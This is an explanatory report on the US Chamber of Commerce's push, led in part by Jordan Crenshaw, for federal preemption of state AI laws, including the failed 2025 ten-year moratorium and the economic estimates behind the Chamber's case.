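# Jordan Crenshaw, the US Chamber of Commerce and federal preemption of state AI laws

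## Who Jordan Crenshaw is and what the ten-year moratorium would have done

Jordan Crenshaw is an American lawyer who leads technology policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a private group and the country's largest business association. The Chamber lobbies Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures for companies of all sizes, local chambers and trade associations. It wants Congress to write one national set of AI rules that overrides the laws states have begun to pass. In 2025 it backed a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the House of Representatives passed the moratorium that May, and the Senate later struck it by 99 votes to 1.

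Crenshaw is senior vice president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jordan Crenshaw* page, he runs its policy team day to day. He also manages a working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations that develops model privacy legislation. He previously practiced law at McGuireWoods and worked for the Virginia attorney general's office and the leadership of the Virginia Senate. He is a different person from Representative Dan Crenshaw, the Texas Republican who sat on the House committee that wrote the moratorium.

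According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, C_TEC works across every business sector, so its constituency is much wider than the companies that build AI. For example, a bank that buys software to score loan applicants has a stake in state AI laws because some apply to buyers as well as developers.

Before AI became the main issue, Crenshaw worked on privacy. He testified on a data privacy bill in North Dakota, among other places, and the Chamber's larger aim was a federal privacy law that would replace the state ones. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Statement for the Record* (2026), which he signed and sent to a House subcommittee in June, Crenshaw wrote that the Chamber had been asking for a single national privacy framework for over a decade. He objected to a "patchwork", the Chamber's word for laws that differ from state to state, and called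 for federal preemption.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where a statute explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer that Congress meant to displace it.

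How much room the states keep depends on whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling, and the Chamber wants a ceiling. Suppose a federal law lets factories release ten units of some pollutant into a river. If that limit is a floor, a state may insist on five but may not allow twenty. If it is a ceiling, the state may do neither. The Clean Water Act sets a floor. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, points out that the act overrides weaker state standards and leaves stricter ones in place. According to a Duke University guide (2022), a floor usually pairs express preemption with a savings clause, which preserves stricter state rules.

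Small differences in wording can decide how much state law a federal law displaces. In the 2026 statement, Crenshaw objects to an earlier privacy bill that would have displaced only state rules "covered by" the federal law. He argues that courts read that phrase narrowly, so Congress would have to copy every obligation in every state's law into the federal one to displace them all, and new kinds of state requirements would still escape preemption. He prefers "related to", which would displace more state rules.

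Unlike a floor or a ceiling, a moratorium suspends state rules without supplying a federal rule. Specialists disagree about what to call that. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats preemption as committing the federal government to positive policies of its own, and the moratorium as a fallback for when it has none. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who support the moratorium, classify it in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* as plain express preemption. They add that Congress did the same thing in 1998, when it limited state taxes on internet access without putting a federal tax in their place. Frazier and Thierer are right about the legal form, since the text explicitly stated what states could not enforce. But Zweifel-Keegan's distinction matters in practice, because a ceiling gives companies a federal rule to follow, while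 the moratorium would have left them with only the general law that already applied.

Supporters cite the 1998 law more than any other precedent, sometimes inaccurately. Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024, modeled on that law. Senator Ted Cruz adopted the phrase at a hearing a year later, and Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, quotes him calling the 1998 law a ten-year moratorium. The law's first term was three years, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, and Congress did not make it permanent until 2016.

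### The House text, clause by clause

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the House's 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) contains the first version, dated May 11. The House changed it in several places before the floor vote. This section uses the version the House passed, as published by the U.S. Congress.

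The moratorium would have bound every state and "political subdivision", including cities and counties. It would have covered local laws such as those in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis that prohibited landlords from using algorithms to set rents. It barred enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to. It applied to existing laws as well as new ones, and would have run for ten years from enactment, with no provision for ending it earlier. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who defended the clause in committee, told colleagues that "No one wants this to go on for ten years" and that Congress should use the time to write its own framework, though the clause did not require Congress to do so.

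The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The last category was the widest, covering any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary statistical credit score fits that description. The technology also had to have "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase the House added after committee. This condition would have excluded very little that companies sell, though it may have excluded software that a state agency builds for itself.

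Then came the exceptions, under the heading "rule of construction". The text listed three conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement in a way that helps AI adoption.
- The law puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, among others) unless federal law imposes it, or unless it comes from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.
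- The law charges no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and falls equally on comparable non-AI systems.

A separate exception, also added after the committee stage, spared any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*).

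The drafting is seriously flawed because "and" joins the three conditions. Under a literal reading, a law had to meet all three to be exempt, so a general consumer protection statute would not qualify, because its primary purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Frazier and Thierer present the conditions as alternatives, any one of which would exempt a law, and Zweifel-Keegan reads them in much the same way. The drafters very likely meant this, since the language about generally applicable laws would otherwise have almost no effect.

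### Three state laws under the ban

Colorado SB 205 is the Chamber's main and clearest example of a harmful state law. As enacted in 2024, it covers "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as those about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) describes the law's core duty. From February 1, 2026, the start date at the time, developers and deployers (businesses that use the systems) had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law presumes reasonable care if a company meets specific duties. Developers must document their systems for the businesses that use them. Deployers must keep a risk management program, carry out impact assessments and tell people when such a system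 is helping to decide about them. After an adverse decision, deployers must give the person reasons and a chance to correct the data and appeal. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are civil.

SB 205 would have become unenforceable on any reading of the moratorium. It imposes documentation and liability rules on AI that would not apply to a bank using a paper checklist, and it has no criminal penalties, so it would not have qualified for the separate exception for laws that carry them. Zweifel-Keegan names it as the kind of law the moratorium targeted. Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who signed it, supported a moratorium, though a spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years.

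Whether states could still have enforced their deepfake laws would have depended on the penalty. A state could still have prosecuted someone for distributing AI-generated sexual images if its law made that a crime. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded in her summary that the ban would have blocked laws giving victims a right to sue, as well as Arizona's civil penalty for deceptive election deepfakes. Where a statute had both a criminal and a civil section, the exception would have saved only the criminal one. It is less certain that the ban covered private suits, because it forbade states to enforce their laws and a victim who sues is not the state, but Cantwell assumed that it did. She also allowed that Washington's law on fabricated intimate images might escape the ban as "content-neutral", a term she did not explain.

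The moratorium was meant to spare ordinary anti-discrimination statutes, such as one that forbids an employer to reject applicants because of race, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Obernolte said in a House hearing that states would remain free to apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI, and the same reasoning covers civil rights law. A court could reach that result by deciding that such a statute does not "regulate" AI, or by applying the exception for generally applicable laws, provided it did not read the "and" in the text strictly.

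Commentators disagree about how safe that was. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* took the broadest view, that states could no longer enforce any non-criminal law where someone had used a computer. That seems too strong, since courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so. But Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means in proposals like this one. Frazier and Thierer advise a state worried about biased lending to strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" instead of for AI alone. But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium protected, so such a law would probably have been suspended too.

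Even if the anti-discrimination statute survived intact, it would not have replaced SB 205, because it lets someone sue after a biased decision, while SB 205 requires companies to look for bias beforehand. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this objection at the House hearing, saying, "Prevention is the cure when it comes to a range of AI harms."

The moratorium's effect on state privacy laws would have been awkward for the Chamber. Crenshaw's 2026 statement praises a model of privacy law that 20 states have adopted, including Virginia and Texas, and lists among its merits the right to opt out of automated profiling in lending, employment and housing. According to Cantwell, the moratorium would have left most of each privacy law in force but stopped states from enforcing the parts that apply to AI, including the profiling opt-out. Kak thought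 one of the exceptions could reasonably be read to save state privacy law, but warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) against counting on courts to agree.

### Why the ban was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they could pass a reconciliation bill without any Democratic votes but would have needed some to pass a stand-alone moratorium.

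The Byrd rule limits that shortcut by keeping provisions with no more than an incidental budget effect out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian then advises the presiding officer on whether it belongs, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision ruled out of order. Frazier and Thierer think the moratorium was weak on two of the rule's six tests, which ask whether a provision changes federal spending or revenue at all and whether any change is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. Supporters could reply that a uniform national market would grow faster and so raise tax receipts, although almost any deregulation would pass on that argument.

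A better answer was to place the ban alongside funding in Section 43201, which began by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI and replace its old business systems. Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" this funding, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. Zweifel-Keegan explained the argument that if differing state laws slow the spread of commercial AI, the department will have less to buy or will buy it less efficiently. He expected critics to find this contrived.

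The text gives them good grounds. The section did not make the money depend on the ban or limit the ban to products the department might buy. The committee draft kept the $500 million available until September 2035, roughly as long as the moratorium would last. The House version cut that to September 2034, so a ban starting in the summer of 2025 would have outlasted the spending it was supposed to protect. The spending also did not help with the committee's budget task, which was to reduce the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025).

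None of this stopped the clause in the House, where the Byrd rule does not apply. The committee approved its part of the bill by 29 votes to 24 on May 14, after rejecting an amendment from Representative Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, to delete the moratorium. On May 21 Sean Heather, another of the Chamber's senior vice presidents, testified for it at a House hearing on AI regulation and called for "a time out" to settle the matter at the federal level. The next day the House passed the whole bill, including the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214.

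## The Chamber's argument for one national rule, and the replies

The Chamber endorsed the moratorium repeatedly in 2025, but Crenshaw himself does not appear to have done so publicly. He came closest on May 8, three days before the date on the first House text. Senator Cruz spoke about AI regulation at a Senate hearing that day, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published Crenshaw's response, which began "Senator Cruz is right." Crenshaw called for "a national policy, rather than a patchwork of state regulations" and offered to work with Cruz on his forthcoming bill. Cruz was already talking about a "learning period" for AI that month, so Crenshaw may have expected the bill to include one, but he didn't mention a moratorium.

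Crenshaw's colleagues explicitly supported the moratorium. Sean Heather, who runs the Chamber's work on international regulation, devoted his opening statement at the May 21 House hearing to Europe's AI Act. When Representative Obernolte then asked him whether the moratorium was a good idea, Heather answered that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, and concluded, "We would support a moratorium" (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026)). On June 6 Richards (2025), then C_TEC's policy director, published an article defending the moratorium. MLex's *US Chamber of Commerce backs plan for 10-year state AI law moratorium* (2025) reported the Chamber's position three days later and quoted Richards, not Crenshaw.

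Also on June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than a hundred other business associations told Senate leaders in a letter that they "strongly support" the moratorium. Most were state and local chambers, and the few national groups included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America. The letter lists only organizations, so Crenshaw's name isn't on it.

### The strictest state and the smallest firms

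Crenshaw's main practical argument is that a company selling in all 50 states ends up following the strictest state's rules. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote in November that such companies are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they have their headquarters. According to the coalition letter, residents of states that choose not to regulate also get a more limited product, because companies build one version that satisfies every state. Thierer, who also testified on May 21, called this the "Sacramento effect". If California's rules shape what a company sells in Texas, Texans live under rules passed by legislators they didn't elect.

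Opponents of the moratorium accept much of this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the moratorium a giveaway to the tech industry but agreed at the hearing that a patchwork is bad for business and consumers. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) conceded that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs.

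Critics have better grounds for doubting how large the problem was. The Chamber usually points to the more than a thousand state and local AI bills introduced by June 2025, but legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. Amba Kak told the committee that about half of the proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes, and such bills matter little to a shop that uses AI to manage its stock.

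The argument is also in tension with itself, because companies that simply follow the strictest state face one rule, which may be a bad one, rather than a patchwork. The patchwork complaint is strongest where obeying one state's law makes it hard to obey another's. Crenshaw gave an example in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on COPPA KOSA Markup* (2026), a letter about children's online safety bills. Maryland restricts the collection of sensitive data, while Colorado SB 205 holds companies responsible for discriminatory AI, and a company can't easily check its software for racial bias without data on people's race. The conflict is less complete than Crenshaw suggests, since each law protects its own state's residents and a company could run the test on data from Coloradans. But the company would still have the real burden of treating the two states differently.

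The Chamber thinks this cost falls hardest on small firms. Richards described differing state laws as a tax on "mom-and-pop shops", which would have to pay lawyers instead of investing. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, told the committee that his own digital-asset startup had struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers to go state by state. Heather could not say how much any of this cost. When Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado asked for data, Heather cited an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one element of Europe's AI Act, and admitted that he knew of no good figures for Colorado's law. The Chamber published its own estimates later that year.

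Kak replied that many small businesses are AI customers, and that the moratorium would leave them exposed to "snake-oil salesmen". A small employer buying hiring software, for example, would have lost the documentation that SB 205 makes developers provide. A legislature can also exempt small firms from a duty, which is much narrower than suspending the whole law. A firm selling in many states would still have to find out which exemptions covered it.

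### Time for Congress

Richards argued that a pause would give Congress "breathing room" to write a federal framework. The coalition letter said only that Congress could use the time to consider and, "as necessary", adopt tailored regulations. The signers therefore didn't commit themselves to any federal rule, and Congress could have decided during the ten-year pause that none was necessary.

Richards cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed two days before the May hearing, as proof that Congress can act. The law requires online platforms to remove real or AI-generated sexual images posted without the subject's consent within two days of the victim's request. According to Thierer, it passed the House by 409 votes to 2. But Kak pointed out that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did.

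Richards also cited the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Obernolte had chaired. In a statement read by a colleague, Pallone objected that the task force's report contained broad concepts but no worked-out legislation. The moratorium also followed neither of the task force's recommendations on preemption, which were that Congress commission a study and that any preemption be precise in its definitions and scope.

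Congress's failure to pass a privacy law is the opponents' strongest evidence that it would not have used the moratorium to legislate. Trahan and Pallone blamed Republican House leaders for killing a bipartisan privacy bill in the previous Congress under pressure from tech companies. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the hearing, answered that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. Who was more at fault hardly matters for judging the moratorium, since Congress passed neither bill.

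Trahan thought a moratorium would make Congress even slower to act, and companies' incentives support her view. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to accept some federal rules in exchange. A ten-year ban would have given them that relief before Congress passed any such rules.

Obernolte drew the opposite lesson from privacy. He said states that already had privacy laws felt a "creative ownership" over them and had become the main opponents of a federal law that would replace them. He wanted to prevent this with AI. This is the best argument for a pause, because displacing a law does get harder once a state has built an agency and a body of practice around it. But Obernolte also said he wanted the pause to last "months, not years", and that the ten-year term was meant to motivate everyone to negotiate. It would have motivated states and consumer groups, but a company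 content with having no AI-specific rules could have waited.

The moratorium's critics also argued that states respond faster. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation* (2025) described states as at the forefront of AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, supported the argument with her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and other artists against unauthorized use of their voice and likeness. She was also working on federal legislation, but asked people to "think of what would happen to individuals" during ten years without state enforcement (Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*). Her press conference on June 18 (Grande's *Sens., AGs Unite To Raise Alarm On State AI Moratorium*, 2025) also featured Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, one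 from each party.

At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) still described Congress as weighing a federal floor. That makes "months" look optimistic, though it doesn't show what Congress would have done under a moratorium.

### Whether existing law covers the harms

The Chamber denied that a moratorium would leave people unprotected. Richards noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive practices, whatever technology a company uses. He added that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against people who break them with AI. Heather argued that governments should regulate "products and services and outcomes" rather than the underlying technology.

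Some of Kak's own examples support the Chamber's argument because they show an agency applying general law to AI. She mentioned that the FTC had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that misidentified shoppers, and against Amazon for keeping recordings of children's voices. Pallone doubted that such enforcement would continue, because the Trump administration was firing the FTC's technical experts and undermining its independence.

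Heather chose a worse example when Representative Marc Veasey raised a *Washington Post* report that New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition cameras in a way inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Heather said this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", since a rule already existed. But the rule was a local restriction on facial recognition, and the moratorium covered cities. Haykel judged that the moratorium could possibly have voided a similar law in Maine, which bars officials from using the technology or contracting for it, unless a court decided that the Maine law covered more than AI. The moratorium might therefore have suspended the ordinance that Heather cited as evidence that existing law suffices.

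The attorneys general had the same problem with the Chamber's assurance. Forty of them wrote to congressional leaders on May 16, 2025, through the National Association of Attorneys General. As Representative Kathy Castor summarized the letter at the hearing, it warned of losing laws on:

- AI-generated explicit material
- deepfakes that mislead voters and consumers
- algorithms that landlords use to set rents
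- spam calls and texts

These officials enforce the general laws that Richards was relying on, and they were telling Congress that they also needed the specific ones.

Most of the letter's complaint stands even with the exceptions in the House text. Haykel found that the Senate's June 5 version dropped the criminal-penalty exception that would have saved some deepfake laws. That version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so it would have affected only states that wanted the money. The exception for generally applicable laws would probably have left fraud law available against some misleading deepfakes and antitrust law against some rent-setting schemes. It would not have saved the local bans on rent-setting software or a rule requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely have voided Utah's disclosure law for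 that reason.

Illinois is the hardest case for Richards, because its AI rule is part of its discrimination law. In 2024 the state amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for race and other protected traits. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Haykel rated this amendment likely to be void under the moratorium. Illinois could still have prosecuted discrimination under the older parts of the act, but a worker who doesn't know that software made the decision has little reason to file a complaint.

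The Chamber had a good answer to anyone who thought the moratorium would abolish all legal protection against AI. But it did not answer the attorneys general's narrower claim that states had passed specific laws where the general ones fell short. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, said at Blackburn's press conference that without state enforcement people would be "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech".

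### The interstate commerce argument

Crenshaw makes his fullest constitutional argument in the March 2026 letter, which concerns children's online safety and privacy bills, not a moratorium on AI laws. He starts from the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several states". He notes that James Madison defended this power as a cure for the economic disorder under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, when states set their own trade policies. Crenshaw argues that because the internet is inherently interstate, a single national standard is the right way to govern it. He adds that the Supreme Court has upheld Congress's authority over the channels of interstate commerce and over activity that substantially affects the national economy.

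The same reasoning extends to most commercial AI and establishes that Congress has the power to override state AI laws, which few opponents deny. Representative Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, said at the hearing that the committee's job was to write one law for the whole nation, but that states had to fill in while Congress failed to do so.

Crenshaw goes too far when he calls the power "exclusive". States often regulate interstate business where Congress has not barred it, provided they don't discriminate against other states or burden commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to use the commerce clause directly against state AI laws. According to the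 Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including those that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". If courts agreed that the Constitution already reserved AI regulation to Congress, the Chamber would have much less need for a federal statute.

Crenshaw's precedents differ in how well they support the moratorium. He cites federal vehicle safety law, which stops a state from setting its own standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of a car's performance. Where there is no federal standard, states can still act, which is the opposite of the moratorium's approach. He also cites the laws that bar states from regulating airline fares and trucking prices. These support the moratorium better, because Congress wanted the market to set prices and did not replace state price controls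 with federal ones. But Congress had already decided that price regulation was a mistake, whereas in 2025 the Chamber was asking it to displace state AI laws before it had decided what rules AI needed.

### From a national standard to a ten-year pause

Most of the Chamber's arguments support a national standard, and they only weakly support a ten-year moratorium. A moratorium would have reduced the cost of complying with many state laws, but a federal ceiling would have done that too and given the attorneys general something to enforce. Castor told Republicans that they were "putting the cart before the horse". Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, wanted Congress to pass national protections before dealing with preemption. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds", in an article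 quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

Obernolte's worry about entrenched state laws could justify a short pause, or one that ended if Congress missed a deadline, but not a ten-year pause with no such condition. Crenshaw's later statements are easier to defend on this point. When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published Crenshaw's call for Congress to "make permanent a clear, consistent national policy".

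The Chamber supports some federal rules, including ones that states would help enforce. Crenshaw and Richards urged policymakers to pass more targeted laws like the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In the March 2026 letter, Crenshaw backed the substance of two bills to protect children online, the Kids Online Safety Act and an update to the federal children's privacy law, and wanted state attorneys general to help enforce them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also listed a national privacy law modeled on Virginia's among C_TEC's priorities for that year. The FTC and attorneys general would enforce that law, and individuals would have no right to sue.

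Some opponents would not accept that bargain either. A House draft released in June 2026 would have required large AI developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years instead of ten (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers still opposed the draft's preemption provisions, arguing that Congress would "tie the hands of lawmakers" while the technology was changing quickly.

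## The economic models and small-business surveys behind the case

Six months after Heather told the House that he knew of no good cost figures for Colorado's law, Crenshaw and Richards wrote in their November 2025 article that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030 because of SB 205. They added that similar rules nationwide could lead the country to lose 92,000 jobs in one scenario, and up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP in another. The Colorado figures come from the Common Sense Institute (CSI), a research group founded by business and community leaders that calls itself a voice for free enterprise. The Chamber produced the national figures itself, building on CSI's method.

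### How 1% became 40,000 jobs

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), CSI's report on the law, used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The user changes an input, such as the cost of doing business in some industry, and the model calculates how prices, investment, hiring and sales would respond in that industry and the rest of the economy. The user has to supply an estimate of what SB 205 would cost a hospital, for example, because REMI can't produce one.

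Young and colleagues assumed a 1% increase in production costs in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. The projected job losses for 2030 ranged from about 1,000 in legal services to more than 13,300 in health care and totaled roughly 40,000. They said they chose 1% because data were scarce and they wanted to show that even a "minimal cost burden" would do real damage. They called the figure highly conservative, but they didn't derive it from anything the law required a company to do.

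Another part of their report allows a rough check on the estimate of 40,000 lost jobs. For personnel decisions such as hiring and firing, they assumed that SB 205 would raise companies' spending on human resources technology, about $236 per employee a year, by up to 10%. That came to about $99 million across the state and 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. If each dollar of compliance cost eliminates about as many jobs in both estimates, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies costs of around $2.7 billion a year. The true rate varies by industry, but $2.7 billion still looks far too high. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's rule on algorithms at a little over half a billion dollars, even though California's economy is about seven times the size of Colorado's.

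The estimates for AI developers vary even more. The economists started from a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. This is the best evidence in the report because it measures what investors did, though the GDPR is a much broader law than SB 205. The economists applied the European declines to Colorado's venture funding and estimated a loss of 328 jobs in the mildest case and 764 in the case they thought more likely. They then cut the growth of the entire technology sector by 40% and got a loss of 30,359 jobs. The European study doesn't support that last step, because venture funding can fall by 40% without the whole sector's growth falling as much. Still, the largest estimate was the most useful to advocates. The Colorado Sun's opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal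 lawmakers* (2026), which the Colorado Chamber of Commerce reposted, cited 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion, which match that scenario.

| Estimate | What the modelers assumed | Projected loss by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, six industries in Colorado | Production costs rise 1% | About 40,000 jobs, over $4 billion in GDP, nearly $7 billion in output |
| Same report, human resources | Spending on HR technology rises 10% | 1,480 jobs, $171 million in GDP |
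| Same report, venture capital | Investment falls by 17% or 39.6% | 328 or 764 jobs, $61 million or $143 million in GDP |
| Same report, technology sector | The sector's growth falls 40% | 30,359 jobs, $5.5 billion in GDP |
| Crenshaw and Richards, national | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 jobs |
| Same article, national | Productivity falls 1% | Up to 713,000 jobs, $53.7 billion in GDP |

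All of these estimates cover only costs. Young and colleagues said they generally left out the effects on consumers, so the totals don't include the benefit to a worker who gets a job because an employer found and fixed a biased screening tool. The Chamber's national figures also omit such benefits.

### The national scenarios

The assumption behind the larger national scenario came from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, which modeled how strict AI rules might affect the state's economy. Its researchers assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient and that individual workers would become less productive, especially high earners. Under these assumptions, a different model, OG-USA, projected a loss of $38 billion and 54,000 jobs a year.

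Young and colleagues noted that this result rested "solely on an empirical assumption", then used REMI to project the effects if the same thing happened in Colorado. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that CSI "also projects a 1% decline in productivity" as a result of the law, and based their national scenario on that decline. CSI had only modeled the decline as a hypothetical, using a number another think tank had assumed. The figure of 713,000 jobs therefore depends on an assumption that the Chamber reported as a finding.

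The assumed 1% is also large. Young and colleagues compared it with forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth, and interpreted it as growth that would not happen. On that reading, a law about documentation, impact assessments and notices would cancel most of the productivity growth that many forecasters expect from AI.

No plausible model would produce 92,000 lost jobs from the smaller scenario's 0.17% slowdown in small-business AI investment. Even if small businesses invest $100 billion a year in AI, which is a generous guess, the slowdown removes only $170 million, or less than $2,000 per lost job. The Chamber may have meant 17%, the figure CSI took from the European study, since a spreadsheet would show 17% as 0.17. If so, the scenario is more believable, but the article understates the shock by a factor of 100.

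Colorado has about 1.9% of the country's jobs and a similar share of its GDP. Scaling up CSI's projected loss of 40,000 jobs in proportion would give about 2.1 million nationally, three times the Chamber's higher figure and 23 times its lower one. The gap alone doesn't discredit either estimate, because part of Colorado's projected loss is business that would move to other states, and companies would gain nothing by moving if every state had the same rules. But that also means some of Colorado's loss would be a gain for Utah or Texas rather than a loss to the country.

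The two headline estimates also differ in the amount lost per job, which is $175,000 in Colorado and about $75,000 nationally. Much of the gap arises because Colorado's $7 billion is a loss of output, while the national $53.7 billion is a loss of GDP. Output includes sales between businesses as well as final sales, so it counts a baker's flour once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. GDP counts the flour only once. Measured by GDP, Colorado would lose a little over $100,000 per job.

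The Chamber's estimates of lost jobs and lost output are hard to reconcile. The 713,000 jobs are about 0.45% of American payroll employment, while $53.7 billion is less than 0.2% of GDP. Output per remaining worker would therefore rise slightly, even though the scenario begins with a fall in productivity. A 1% loss of productivity across a $30 trillion economy should also reduce output by something like $300 billion. This doesn't prove that the Chamber ran the model badly. It may have applied the 1% to only some industries, or the job figure may add together several years of losses, as some of CSI's figures do. But the article doesn't give the inputs, and without them the two estimates can't be relied on together.

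### SB 205 never took effect

Crenshaw and Richards also misdescribed the law. They wrote that it imposed subjective requirements concerning discrimination "against forms of political expression". *Senate Floor Amendment* (Rodriguez, 2024), the Senate sponsor's rewrite of the bill, defined algorithmic discrimination by traits such as age, color, disability and ethnicity. The enacted list also includes race, religion, sex and any other classification protected by state or federal law, but it doesn't name political expression. "Subjective" is a fairer complaint, since companies had to judge what counted as reasonable care. Their article was about small firms, but the law excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk management and impact assessment duties.

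The article's start date for the law, June 30, 2026, was correct as of that November. Colorado had already postponed it from February, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as a lighter regime that still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions. Scace notes that the old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one is mainly about notice.

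So nobody will ever be able to compare CSI's projections with what SB 205 did. Some opponents think the law did harm anyway. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the Colorado Senate, said of technology businesses that it "actually ran some off" (CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*). That could well be true, because companies plan around laws before they take effect. But her claim is about uncertainty in 2024 and 2025, while the 40,000-job projection is based on a cost that companies would have begun paying in 2026.

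The repeal also complicates the case for preemption, because Colorado narrowed its own law without an order from Congress, and business helped write the new version. According to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, the bill closely followed a draft from a group that Polis had convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber can answer that companies spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect, and that the new rules are still a burden.

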